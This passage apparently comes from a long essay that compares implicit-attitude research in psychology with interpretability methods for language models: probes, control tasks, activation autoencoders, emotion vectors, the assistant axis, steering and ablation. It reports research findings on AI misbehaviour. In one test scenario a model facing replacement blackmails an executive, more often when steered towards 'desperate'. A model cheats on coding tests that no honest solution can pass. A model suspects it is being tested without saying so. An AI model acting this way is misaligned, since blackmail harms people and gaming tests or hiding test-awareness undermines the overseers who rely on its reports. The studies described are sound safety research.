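| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 70.8 ± 14.9 |
| Judged answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 37.0 ± 24.9 |

Qwen scores as slightly introverted on PVNI and the shorter questionnaire, but as extraverted on the longer questionnaire and the judged answers. Its scores on PVNI and the longer questionnaire differ by almost 24 points, nearly ten times PVNI's standard deviation. The order of the models also depends on the method. Mistral is the most extraverted and Qwen the least by PVNI, and the order is reversed in the judged answers. However, Mistral's judged score varies so much that its place is uncertain.

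The two measures agree in some places. For example, Qwen's agreeableness is 93.4 by PVNI and 93.3 by the judged answers. But both numbers depend on ratings from the same judge, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

A small standard deviation shows that PVNI is reliable across wordings, but not that 42.9 is closer to the truth than 66.7, because a method can return the same wrong answer ten times. Some of the stability probably comes from the anchors, since a model told to be very outgoing or very reserved will tend to get a rating near one end of the scale however the researchers phrase the instruction. Ma and colleagues say their main claim is lower variance across prompts, and that they do not claim an absolute calibration that would hold with any judge.

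### Exact numbers on an arbitrary scale

Twenty years ago, psychologists argued about whether recording someone's reaction times meant observing the trait behind them. Blanton and Jaccard (*Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, 2006) call a scale arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score places a person on the underlying attribute, or how much of the attribute one extra point represents. For example, a depression score of 35 out of 50 can't be interpreted until someone knows what people who score 35 are like.

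Blanton and Jaccard argue that the milliseconds recorded by the IAT measure time exactly but have an unknown relation to preference, even though a physical unit makes the test look less arbitrary than a questionnaire. Someone who takes 800 milliseconds in one pairing and 400 in the other took twice as long, but this doesn't show how strong their preference is. Similarly, a computer can report that an answer's projection on the extraversion direction is 3.8172, and every digit may describe the network correctly, but nobody knows how much extraversion that number represents.

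A scale can be arbitrary even if the measure is perfectly reliable and valid. Blanton and Jaccard invent a measure of height that adds 200 to a person's height in feet and multiplies the result by 40. It ranks everyone correctly, but a score of 8,400 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the formula. The score starts to mean something once they learn that a newborn scores 8,060, their father 8,240 and a one-storey house 8,800.

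This suggests that researchers could tie particular readout scores to particular events. In Blanton and Jaccard's example, people rate two music CDs, and a difference of zero between the ratings ought to mean no preference. To check, the researcher lets everyone take one CD home. People with a difference of zero should choose each CD about half the time, and if they don't, the neutral point is somewhere else. *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice* uses this approach on data from published studies to support the critics' view that the IAT's neutral point lies above zero. For an extraversion readout, researchers could look for the score at which a model recommends the party and the quiet evening equally often.

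Greenwald, Sriram and Nosek objected to Blanton and Jaccard's requirement that researchers map a score onto a "true score" for the underlying attribute. They have a point, since nobody can look up a true score. But the height example requires only some familiar objects with known scores, and trait readouts currently have very few of those. In the closing lines of their article, which *Making Metrics Less Arbitrary* reprints, Blanton and Jaccard write that "No new methodology is going to expose psychological constructs to the naked eye." They didn't expect better instruments to remove the need for such reference points.

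### Several causes behind one score

Even a score with a well-understood scale can have more than one cause. Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, illustrate this with the Stroop task, in which people see colour words printed in the wrong colour, such as "blue" in red ink, and have to name the ink. A young child who knows the colours but can't read will make few mistakes because the words don't interfere. An adult may do equally well, but only by suppressing the habit of reading the word.

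The IAT works in a similar way. On a test about age, one person may only weakly associate old people with bad things, while another has a strong association and overcomes it. Sherman and Klein point out that psychologists usually treat the Stroop task as a measure of self-control and the IAT as a measure of associations, but performance on each depends on both.

Some researchers recommend mathematical models that estimate several processes from one person's responses. The Quad model, for example, includes four processes: an association comes to mind, the person detects the correct response, the person overcomes the association, and the person guesses. Suppose two people always detect the correct response, so they make an error only when the association comes to mind and they fail to overcome it. The association comes to mind for the first person on 10% of the difficult trials, and they never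 overcome it. It comes to mind for the second person on 50% of those trials, and they overcome it four times out of five. Both make errors on 10% of the difficult trials. Real participants also guess and sometimes fail to detect the correct response, so the Quad model uses their errors across easy and difficult pairings to estimate how much each process contributes.

Sherman and Klein report that, when researchers apply this model, older people's greater bias on IATs seems to come largely from a weaker ability to overcome associations rather than from a difference in attitudes. They also describe a study in which people's estimates for detecting the correct response and overcoming bias were as strongly related between a Black/white test and a flower/insect test as between two tests about race. So part of a race IAT score reflects general mental skills that have nothing to do with race.

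Someone with full access to a network can separate causes much more directly. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives. An activation is therefore a sum of contributions from the layers before it, and so is its projection on a trait direction. The warmth readout of 3.8 from the earlier example might break down into 0.5 from the token itself, 2.1 from one layer and 1.2 from all the others. This breakdown is exact, whereas the Quad model's numbers are estimates that depend on a theory of how people do the task.

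But recording a network's parts doesn't show what they represent. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of the units in a language model respond to only one concept, and they suggest that artificial networks may represent information in a more tangled way than brains do. A researcher who finds that one layer supplies 2.1 of the 3.8 still has to find out what that layer was responding to. Sherman and Klein say the Quad model's parameters need the same kind of check. For example, until someone shows that a parameter named after self-control falls when people are distracted or rushed, its name is a guess about what it measures.

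Most researchers who publish readouts skip this work and report only the total. The instructions published by Ma and colleagues show why the total is likely to mix several causes. One outgoing persona is also "upbeat" and "animated", and its reserved counterpart is "calm". Another outgoing persona keeps conversations going, while its counterpart ends them quickly. The difference between the resulting activations probably reflects good mood and long-windedness as well as sociability, and may partly reflect the character the model has been told to play. A model that writes long, cheerful answers about staying at home could then score as an extravert. Psychology's caution about process purity applies less strongly to models, because researchers can separate the causes, but it still applies to any readout for which nobody has done so.

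### Did the probe find the trait or learn the task?

A linear probe can usually separate its training texts under any labelling, even a random one, because there are several thousand activations per token and often only a few hundred texts. Researchers therefore test probes on new texts, which catches simple overfitting. But a probe can still do well on new texts by recognising words and learning which label goes with each, and its success then depends little on anything the language model has computed.

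Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The language model can't have learned anything about labels that the researchers invented afterwards, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. Selectivity is their term for accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

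A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally informative based on the real task alone.

The control can also change which layer researchers choose. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may simply be easier to recognise from the first layer. Researchers who pick the layer where a trait direction best separates their texts could be making a similar mistake.

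*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label every time. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, and the task may be rather trivial and unlike language. The objection seems fair, and it is a reason to design each control around the shortcuts a particular probe could take.

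*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover the answer when it responds directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, so they had picked up more than position.

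Another check is to run the analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found signs that the fish was responding to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running thousands of tests at once. Similarly, the paper reports that when the language model BERT was given completely random weights, a simple probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones to some extent. Random calculations scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still find traces of "terrible" and "wonderful". Researchers who want to show that a model has learned to represent a trait should therefore report how much better the probe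 does on the trained model than on a random one.

Neither check would catch a probe that is named for one trait but detects something else. Suppose a researcher labels texts as extraverted or introverted, all the extraverted ones happen to be longer, and the probe learns to detect length. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with length, so the control probe does badly and the real one looks highly selective. To find the mistake, the researcher needs to test the probe on short texts by extraverted characters and long texts by introverted ones. Even a correctly named probe may detect information that the model never uses, and only an intervention can reveal this.

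*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the underlying problem is identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same recordings equally well. This is the best answer to the argument from full observability. If the sociable texts in a study are always cheerful, a direction for sociability and a direction for cheerfulness will give almost the same scores, and recording every activation for a million more such texts won't distinguish them. A few texts with only one of the two traits would help more.

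### A readout that doesn't start from a chosen trait

With all these methods, a researcher first decides what to look for, such as extraversion, deception or parts of speech. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that doesn't require this decision. It uses two additional language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation vector (the list of numbers for one token at one layer) and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor then reconstructs the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

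Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 means it is perfect. Their trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, so a description of a few hundred words preserves much of the information in the vector but also loses a good deal.

The method can reveal behavior that researchers probably wouldn't have prepared a trait direction for in advance. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, and in one case replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker because of very slight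 cues. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

A fluent description can also be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but a claim that a model suspects something can't be checked that way.

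The training objective doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because it rewards truth only as far as it helps the reconstructor. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so unlike a simple projection, it may infer things the vector doesn't contain. Its habits come partly from its first stage of training, when it learned from summaries written by another Claude model. The prompt for those summaries asked what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this wording is leading. Researchers also have to choose a layer, and their choice can change what they find. In one experiment, a system trained on a later layer didn't mention a concept that a system trained near the middle had found.

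The researchers validated the method much as psychologists validate a test. They wanted to know whether the descriptions could reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it hadn't written this down. They couldn't observe the suspicion, so they varied how suspicious the model ought to be. They compared test scenarios with ordinary use, rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The descriptions generally changed in the expected direction. The researchers also sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations showed suspicion, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of test scenarios, including seven in which the model never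 expressed suspicion in writing.

This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about suspicion, but it doesn't provide a scale for measuring suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The rate would change if they sampled 100 tokens instead of 50.

The descriptions can also leave out something that is certainly there. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had stated. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long and mostly missed the relevant sentences, but even descriptions of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test. So the model may have a trait that a description doesn't mention. A trait direction fails in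 a different way, because it gives any text, even a tax form, an extraversion score.

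## Does the readout show the model's own trait or its knowledge of the trait?

A model needs some representation of cruelty to write a convincing scene about a cruel prison guard. A cruelty readout from that scene may be high even if the model is always kind to its users. Psychologists have argued about a similar problem with the IAT since the early 2000s, because the test may measure what a person favours or only their knowledge of what others favour.

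### The person with the peanut allergy

Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, illustrate the problem with someone who has a severe peanut allergy but grew up in a culture that likes peanuts. This person may gag at the sight of peanuts, but may also know that George Washington Carver invented hundreds of uses for them and that one brand's mascot wears a top hat. In an IAT, they have to sort peanuts and pleasant words with the same key as fast as they can. Any positive fact that comes to mind makes this easier, so they will seem fonder of peanuts than they are.

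Olson and Fazio call such facts extrapersonal associations, which people have in memory but which play no part in their own evaluation. If a person dislikes a group, regrets the dislike and tries to correct for it, Olson and Fazio would still count it as that person's own attitude, not as an extrapersonal association.

Olson and Fazio suspected that the standard IAT encourages people to use extrapersonal associations, because the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" suggest a general standard and the error messages imply that there is a right answer. Their personalized version uses the labels "I like" and "I don't like" and has no error messages. In two of their four experiments, they also replaced words such as "freedom" and "murder" with things that students disagree about, such as coffee and football.

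In the first experiment, 73 non-Black students took both versions of a race IAT. The average bias, on a variant of the D score, was 0.48 on the standard test and 0.36 on the personalized one. In the second experiment, which changed only the labels and error messages, the average slowing was 209 milliseconds on the standard test and 167 on the personalized one, but the difference on the D variant (0.51 against 0.46) was not significant.

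The biggest change was in a test of apples against candy bars. Among 59 students, the standard IAT correlated at .09 with a combined measure of what they said they liked, ate and would choose, while the personalized IAT correlated at .69. The improvement was smaller in a test of attitudes to George W. Bush and Al Gore, from .45 with the standard IAT to .81 with the personalized one, and it was not significant on the D variant.

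These samples are small, and there is another explanation for the higher correlations. *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test Increases Explicit Evaluation of Target Concepts* draws on 15,667 participants and reports that the new labels make people more likely to rate the things they are supposed to sort. For example, they may press "I like" for a face they should have classified by race. The personalized test would then agree better with questionnaires because it, too, would partly be collecting explicit ratings. *Detecting Attitude Change with the Implicit Association Test* suggests, from two experiments, that the personalized version is better at detecting changes in attitude, but a questionnaire might be too.

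### Do IAT scores follow what people think others favour?

In 2008, Nosek and Hansen tested the idea more directly in *The associations in our heads belong to us*. They compared people's IAT scores with their own reported attitudes and with their impression of what most people, or society, favoured.

| Topic | Participants | Correlation of IAT with own attitude | Correlation of IAT with perceived attitude of others |
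|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white Americans (students) | 142 | .31 | .00 |
| Black and white Americans (website visitors) | 218 | .37 | −.09 |
| Peanuts and shellfish | 235 | .51 | .10 |
| John Kerry and George W. Bush | 365 | .63 | .20 |
| Candy bars and apples | 371 | .37 | .03 |

Nosek and Hansen then repeated the comparison for 95 topics, with about 100,000 completed sessions. The indirect measure had a median correlation of .36 with people's own attitudes and .04 with the attitudes they thought others held. When Nosek and Hansen controlled for people's own attitudes, the second correlation fell to about .01. People who thought that others favoured white people also expected more discrimination in hiring (a correlation of .51), so their impressions of the culture were not just noise.

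This is strong evidence that people don't get high scores on a race IAT simply because they are more aware of other people's prejudice. However, a correlation can detect only influences that differ between people. If everyone in a country absorbed the same associations, and these raised every D score by 0.2, the average would rise but the correlations would stay the same. Nosek and Hansen reply that people disagree widely about what their culture favours. But they also distinguish cultural knowledge, which people can report, from cultural experience, which may leave associations that people can't report. People could therefore disagree about what their culture favours and still share much of the same cultural experience.

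An experiment by Han, Olson and Fazio (2006), in *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test*, shows how hard it is to separate a person's own attitude from their knowledge of other people's. As Nosek and Hansen describe it, participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another was bad, and some then watched a video of children who preferred the bad one. The participants called the children's answers silly, but the video still affected their IAT scores. Han and colleagues concluded that the test picks up extrapersonal associations, which people don't use in their own evaluations. Nosek and Hansen argue that the video created a real association, which belongs to the person wherever it came from and could affect what they do later. Olson, Fazio and Han continued to defend the distinction in *Conceptualizing Personal and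 Extrapersonal Associations*. The participants' later behaviour could provide evidence, since an extrapersonal association shouldn't affect how they treat the objects outside the test.

Researchers can use text to measure a culture's associations without asking anyone to report them. *Predicting Implicit Attitudes with Natural Language Data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) combined word representations learned from text with people's ratings of words. The resulting predictions matched indirectly measured attitudes better than people's self-reports did. *Echoes of Culture*, which covers modern English, historical English and 53 other languages, links language more closely to indirect measures than to self-reports.

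These results are compatible with Nosek and Hansen's. A body of text gives the same prediction for everyone, so it can help explain why the average score for cats and dogs differs from the average for rich and poor people, but not why two people score differently on cats and dogs. Culture may largely set the average, while people's own attitudes explain some of the variation around it.

### Why a model has to know every trait

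In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token in documents written mostly by people. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents desperation will predict stories better. The same is true of cruelty, warmth and extraversion. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant. The model still needs to understand other characters, if only to discuss a novel or notice that a user is upset.

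A person with a peanut allergy may never have heard of the mascot, but a large model will have learned what people associate with almost every trait, including those its developers don't want it to show. Finding a trait direction therefore shows very little by itself about whether the model has the trait. Researchers could find a warmth direction in any model that can act both warm and cold on request, however it acts by default.

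### Emotion vectors in Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. To get a direction, or vector, for each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations varied on neutral text.

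The stories were about invented people, so the vectors started out as representations of what the model knows about emotions. They respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was still cheerful. So even for a user's message, the readout may reflect how dangerous the situation is rather than how the user feels.

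Which vector is active also depends on which person is relevant at that point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which one person felt one emotion and another felt a different one. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while activation of the other vector stayed low.

The researchers tested whether the model has a separate representation for its own character's emotions, using dialogues in which they varied the feelings of the human and the AI assistant independently. They built one set of vectors for the speaker's emotions and another for the listener's. The two sets were almost at right angles, so you can tell little about a score on one from a score on the other. But the speaker vectors were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and much the same when the researchers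 renamed the two "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model distinguishes the speaker from the listener, but this study found no separate set of emotion vectors for Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that would show up even when a character hid the emotion or talked about something else. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions. It was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that the model may recover a character's emotion from earlier tokens when needed, rather than maintain a lasting state.

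The vectors do affect what Claude does. The researchers gave the model pairs of activities, asked which it preferred, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

In another test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector, at a strength of 5% of the activations' average length, the rate rose to 72%. When they added the "calm" vector at the same strength, the rate fell to zero.

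On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers pushed strongly against "desperate" and in about 70% when they pushed equally strongly towards it. The effect does not always show in the text. In one example with a weaker push towards "desperate", the model cheated in a calm, professional tone. A direction that represents desperation in story characters can therefore affect the model's own work. Under Olson and Fazio's definition, an extrapersonal association doesn't contribute to the person's evaluation, so it would be hard to call this association extrapersonal.

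Sofroniew and colleagues call this a functional emotion and say it doesn't imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support even for the functional claim. It argues that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues report a consistent representation for each emotion, and that emotions in animals and people reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's vectors only modulate its output. These arguments are a fair reason not to equate the vectors with human emotions, but the blackmail results don't depend on that comparison.

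### Separating the trait from the knowledge

One possible remedy is to read activations only where the assistant is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues tried this with eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the assistant's, such as an angry complaint about a useless answer. They compared emotion scores at the last token of the user's message with those at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (.11). Scores at the colon predicted the emotions in the first 20 tokens of the reply better than scores on the user's message did (.87 against .59).

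This helps to separate the assistant from the user, but not from the other characters it may play. A model that writes a sad poem on request produces sad tokens in its own turn. When the researchers searched transcripts from the model's training for strong emotion readouts, most of those they found came from passages where the task called for emotional writing, such as role-play, or where the model was reading about someone else's situation.

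Contrasting self with others doesn't solve this either, because the "self" in the dialogue experiment was whoever was speaking. There is some evidence that models represent themselves in other ways. *The Assistant Axis* cites a study by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found a direction in a small Llama model that was active when the model correctly recognized its own writing. Adding or subtracting this direction could make the model claim or deny that it had written a text. But recognizing one's own writing is a kind of knowledge, and it doesn't show whether the model is warm or cruel.

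A more promising approach is to find where the model's activations lie when nobody has assigned it a role. *The Assistant Axis* does this for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and pirate, and answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to professional ones that resemble an AI assistant.

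They then located the model's ordinary answers among the roles. Suppose that the roles' scores on a direction run from −4 to 6 and the default answers score 5.7. The default's relative position is

(5.7 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.97

On the main direction, the default was 0.03 from the top of the range. On the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The models can play both a ghost and a consultant, so their knowledge covers the whole range of the main direction, but without a role they stay close to one end. That closeness is much better evidence of a trait than the existence of the direction.

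The Assistant Axis is the average activation for default answers minus the average for all the roles. Pushing Qwen's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. For example, when it was playing an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it said it was born in São Paulo.

They also tried preventing the models from moving too far away. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a minimum score, the rule is

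new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

With a minimum of 5, an activation that scores 2 gets an extra 3 units along the axis, while one that scores 6 doesn't change. Applying this minimum at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts designed to defeat safety training by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on tests of ability. The default position therefore matters for behaviour, but distance from it doesn't measure how harmful a character's answers are, since angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant and the demons gave more harmful answers.

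Comparing a model before and after post-training is another way to account for knowledge. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured their activity just before the assistant's reply. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active. The changes on neutral prompts closely matched those on emotionally difficult ones (.90). Both versions have the concept of gloom, so knowledge alone can't easily explain this shift. However, the comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both versions.

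### Is there a trait behind the character?

All these methods describe the assistant, which may be just one of the characters the model writes. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to someone in the author's novel. A novelist who writes about a murderer needn't be murderous, and on this view a readout describes only the character. The model's use of the same vectors for every speaker fits this view, as does the failure to find a lasting emotional state. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction also fits, because it reversed when a conversation called for a different role.

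The assistant also seems to be a mixture of characters learned in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer their pretrained-only versions. When completing the phrase "My job is to", the steered models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a spiritual purpose.

The assistant's position on the axis can also shift during a conversation. It stayed steady in simulated conversations about coding, but drifted away when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the assistant about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. That looks more like a response to the situation than a fixed trait, though each message also reflects the conversation before it.

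The comparison with a novelist has a weakness. We can judge novelists' traits from how they live outside their books, but a deployed model does nearly all its work as the assistant or some other character. If a desperate assistant blackmails someone, the victim is harmed even if the model was only simulating desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar argument against dismissing the vectors as mere character simulation.

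Someone who thinks that models have traits of their own can also point to stable tendencies in which characters a model plays and how easily it leaves them. Under the same kind of steering, Qwen was the most likely to claim it had lived as a human, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities. Qwen also showed some tendency to return to its default character. After a prompt had made it play a broker of inside information, a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. Post-training must have stored such tendencies in the weights, and a readout from a single conversation would show only part of them.

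It seems best to treat a readout as describing the character that is speaking, and to attribute a trait to the model only when its default character shows that trait across many situations. The studies found no trait that a model keeps in every role, but they weren't designed to look for one, and a simple linear probe could miss it. To look for one, researchers could give two models the same hundred roles and compare them role by role. If one model were more cautious in every role, whether pirate, judge or schoolteacher, the difference would be hard to attribute to the characters.

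## What can steering and ablation show that attitude research could not?

Even if IAT scores correlated strongly with behaviour, the associations behind the scores might not cause the behaviour. Someone who grew up among prejudiced people may have absorbed a negative association with Black people and also learned to sit further away from them, and either might persist without the other. To test for causation, researchers need to change the association and see whether the behaviour changes too.

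### What happened when psychologists changed the scores

Psychologists have tried hundreds of times to change people's results on implicit measures. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures varied widely. In *Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?*, Lai mentions studies that taxed people's mental resources, threatened their self-esteem or showed them videos of Black people who contradicted stereotypes.

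The scores changed only slightly. Compared with a neutral procedure, attempts to directly weaken an association lowered bias scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Giving people a goal, such as avoiding bias, lowered them by 0.29, and taxing their mental resources raised them by 0.24. The effects of threats and moods were too small to distinguish from zero. Forscher and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

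Behaviour changed even less. Procedures that directly weakened associations changed it by only 0.10 standard deviations. Threats changed it by 0.39 but had almost no effect on the scores (0.05), so they probably affected behaviour by some other route. Forscher and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each procedure's effect on behaviour passed through the score. They multiplied the procedure's effect on the score by the relation between score and behaviour. In the 63 studies with enough data, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

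This doesn't prove that associations have no effect on behaviour. Scores and behaviour correlated at only .09 across these experiments. Even if that whole correlation were causal, lowering the score by 0.23 standard deviations should change behaviour by only about 0.23 × 0.09 = 0.02 standard deviations, and a single experiment would need tens of thousands of participants to detect that. Only 3% of the samples received more than one session, so longer training might have a larger effect. But the result is evidence against the hope that a short exercise that lowers people's IAT scores will noticeably change how they treat others.

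Psychologists can influence an association only through what a person sees, hears and does, and those experiences also affect the rest of the person's mind. A video of admirable Black people may weaken a negative association, but it may also remind viewers that prejudice is wrong or reveal what the experimenter hopes to find. In some studies, researchers told people to fake the test, which can change the score without changing the association.

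Forscher and colleagues therefore couldn't choose between several explanations. The tests may have been too noisy to reveal mediation, or the procedures may have changed the scores through processes other than associations. Associations may also be a "scar" left by a social environment that keeps pairing the same ideas, and have little causal force of their own. Studies of newly formed attitudes are a reason to doubt this last explanation. In one that Forscher and colleagues describe, people read about policy proposals that the researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans, and the attribution's effect on stated attitudes seemed to pass through indirectly measured attitudes.

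Forscher and colleagues conclude that attitude research needs a procedure that strongly and unambiguously changes the associations themselves. Language model researchers have something close to this for activations.

### Two ways to change an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a trait direction to the activations at one layer, and ablation subtracts their projection on that direction. If h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push, then

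steering: new h = h + αv

ablation: new h = h − (h·v)v

The model then continues its forward pass with the new numbers. The warmth direction from the earlier example was (0.6, 0.8), and an answer with activations (5, 1) had a warmth readout of 3.8. Here is what happens to that answer, including a push of the same size in a different direction, (0.8, −0.6):

| Intervention | Calculation | New activations | Warmth readout |
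|---|---|---|---|
| None | | (5, 1) | 3.8 |
| Steering, α = 2 | (5, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (6.2, 2.6) | 5.8 |
| Ablation | (5, 1) − 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.72, −2.04) | 0 |
| Push of 2 in the other direction | (5, 1) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) | (6.6, −0.2) | 3.8 |

Researchers can steer or ablate a model's activations in one run and compare it with another run that is otherwise identical. To make the same comparison in a person, psychologists would have to weaken one association without changing the person's mood or motives.

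Steering and ablation support different conclusions. If steering along a direction makes the answers warmer, the direction can produce warmth, but the model may not normally use it for that. Steering Claude towards "desperate" makes it blackmail someone more often, which is evidence of the same kind. If ablating the warmth direction makes the answers less warm, their warmth depended on it, at least in that situation.

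In the example, ablation sets the readout to 0, which is colder than the average of 1.0 for cold answers. If the model becomes unfriendly after ablation, the cause may be this unusually low value rather than the loss of information about warmth. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the readout to a typical value instead. Setting it to the midpoint of 3.5 changes the activations only slightly, from (5, 1) to (4.82, 0.76).

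Both interventions need controls that make the same change with a random direction of equal size, because a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model. If steering towards "deception" produces more false answers, the model may be lying more, or it may just be making more mistakes. If it is just making more mistakes, a random push of the same size should increase false answers about as much. Researchers should try many random directions, since any single one could have an unusual effect by chance.

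Ablating a trait direction can change the activations much more than ablating a random direction, which makes comparing their effects unfair. If a model has 4,096 activations per token, the component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 as long as the activation vector, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Removing that component does almost nothing, so a trait direction whose component is half as long as the vector will easily look more important. Subtracting equally long vectors in both cases would be fairer.

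### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

Experiments on role-play show how an intervention can overturn a plausible explanation. A language model can explain that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it will say the opposite when playing Aristotle. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses linear truth probes to test whether role-play also changes what the model internally represents as true. A post of the same name describes comparing false statements the character would have believed with ones the character would not have. For a medieval astronomer, these might be "The Sun orbits the Earth" and "The Sun orbits the Moon". If a probe scores only the first as more true during role-play, its scores have shifted towards the character's beliefs and the probe has not just stopped working.

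In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether a shift in truth-probe scores explains the answers a model gives when it plays a persona. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) played a European scholar living in 1500. They accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true under the persona.

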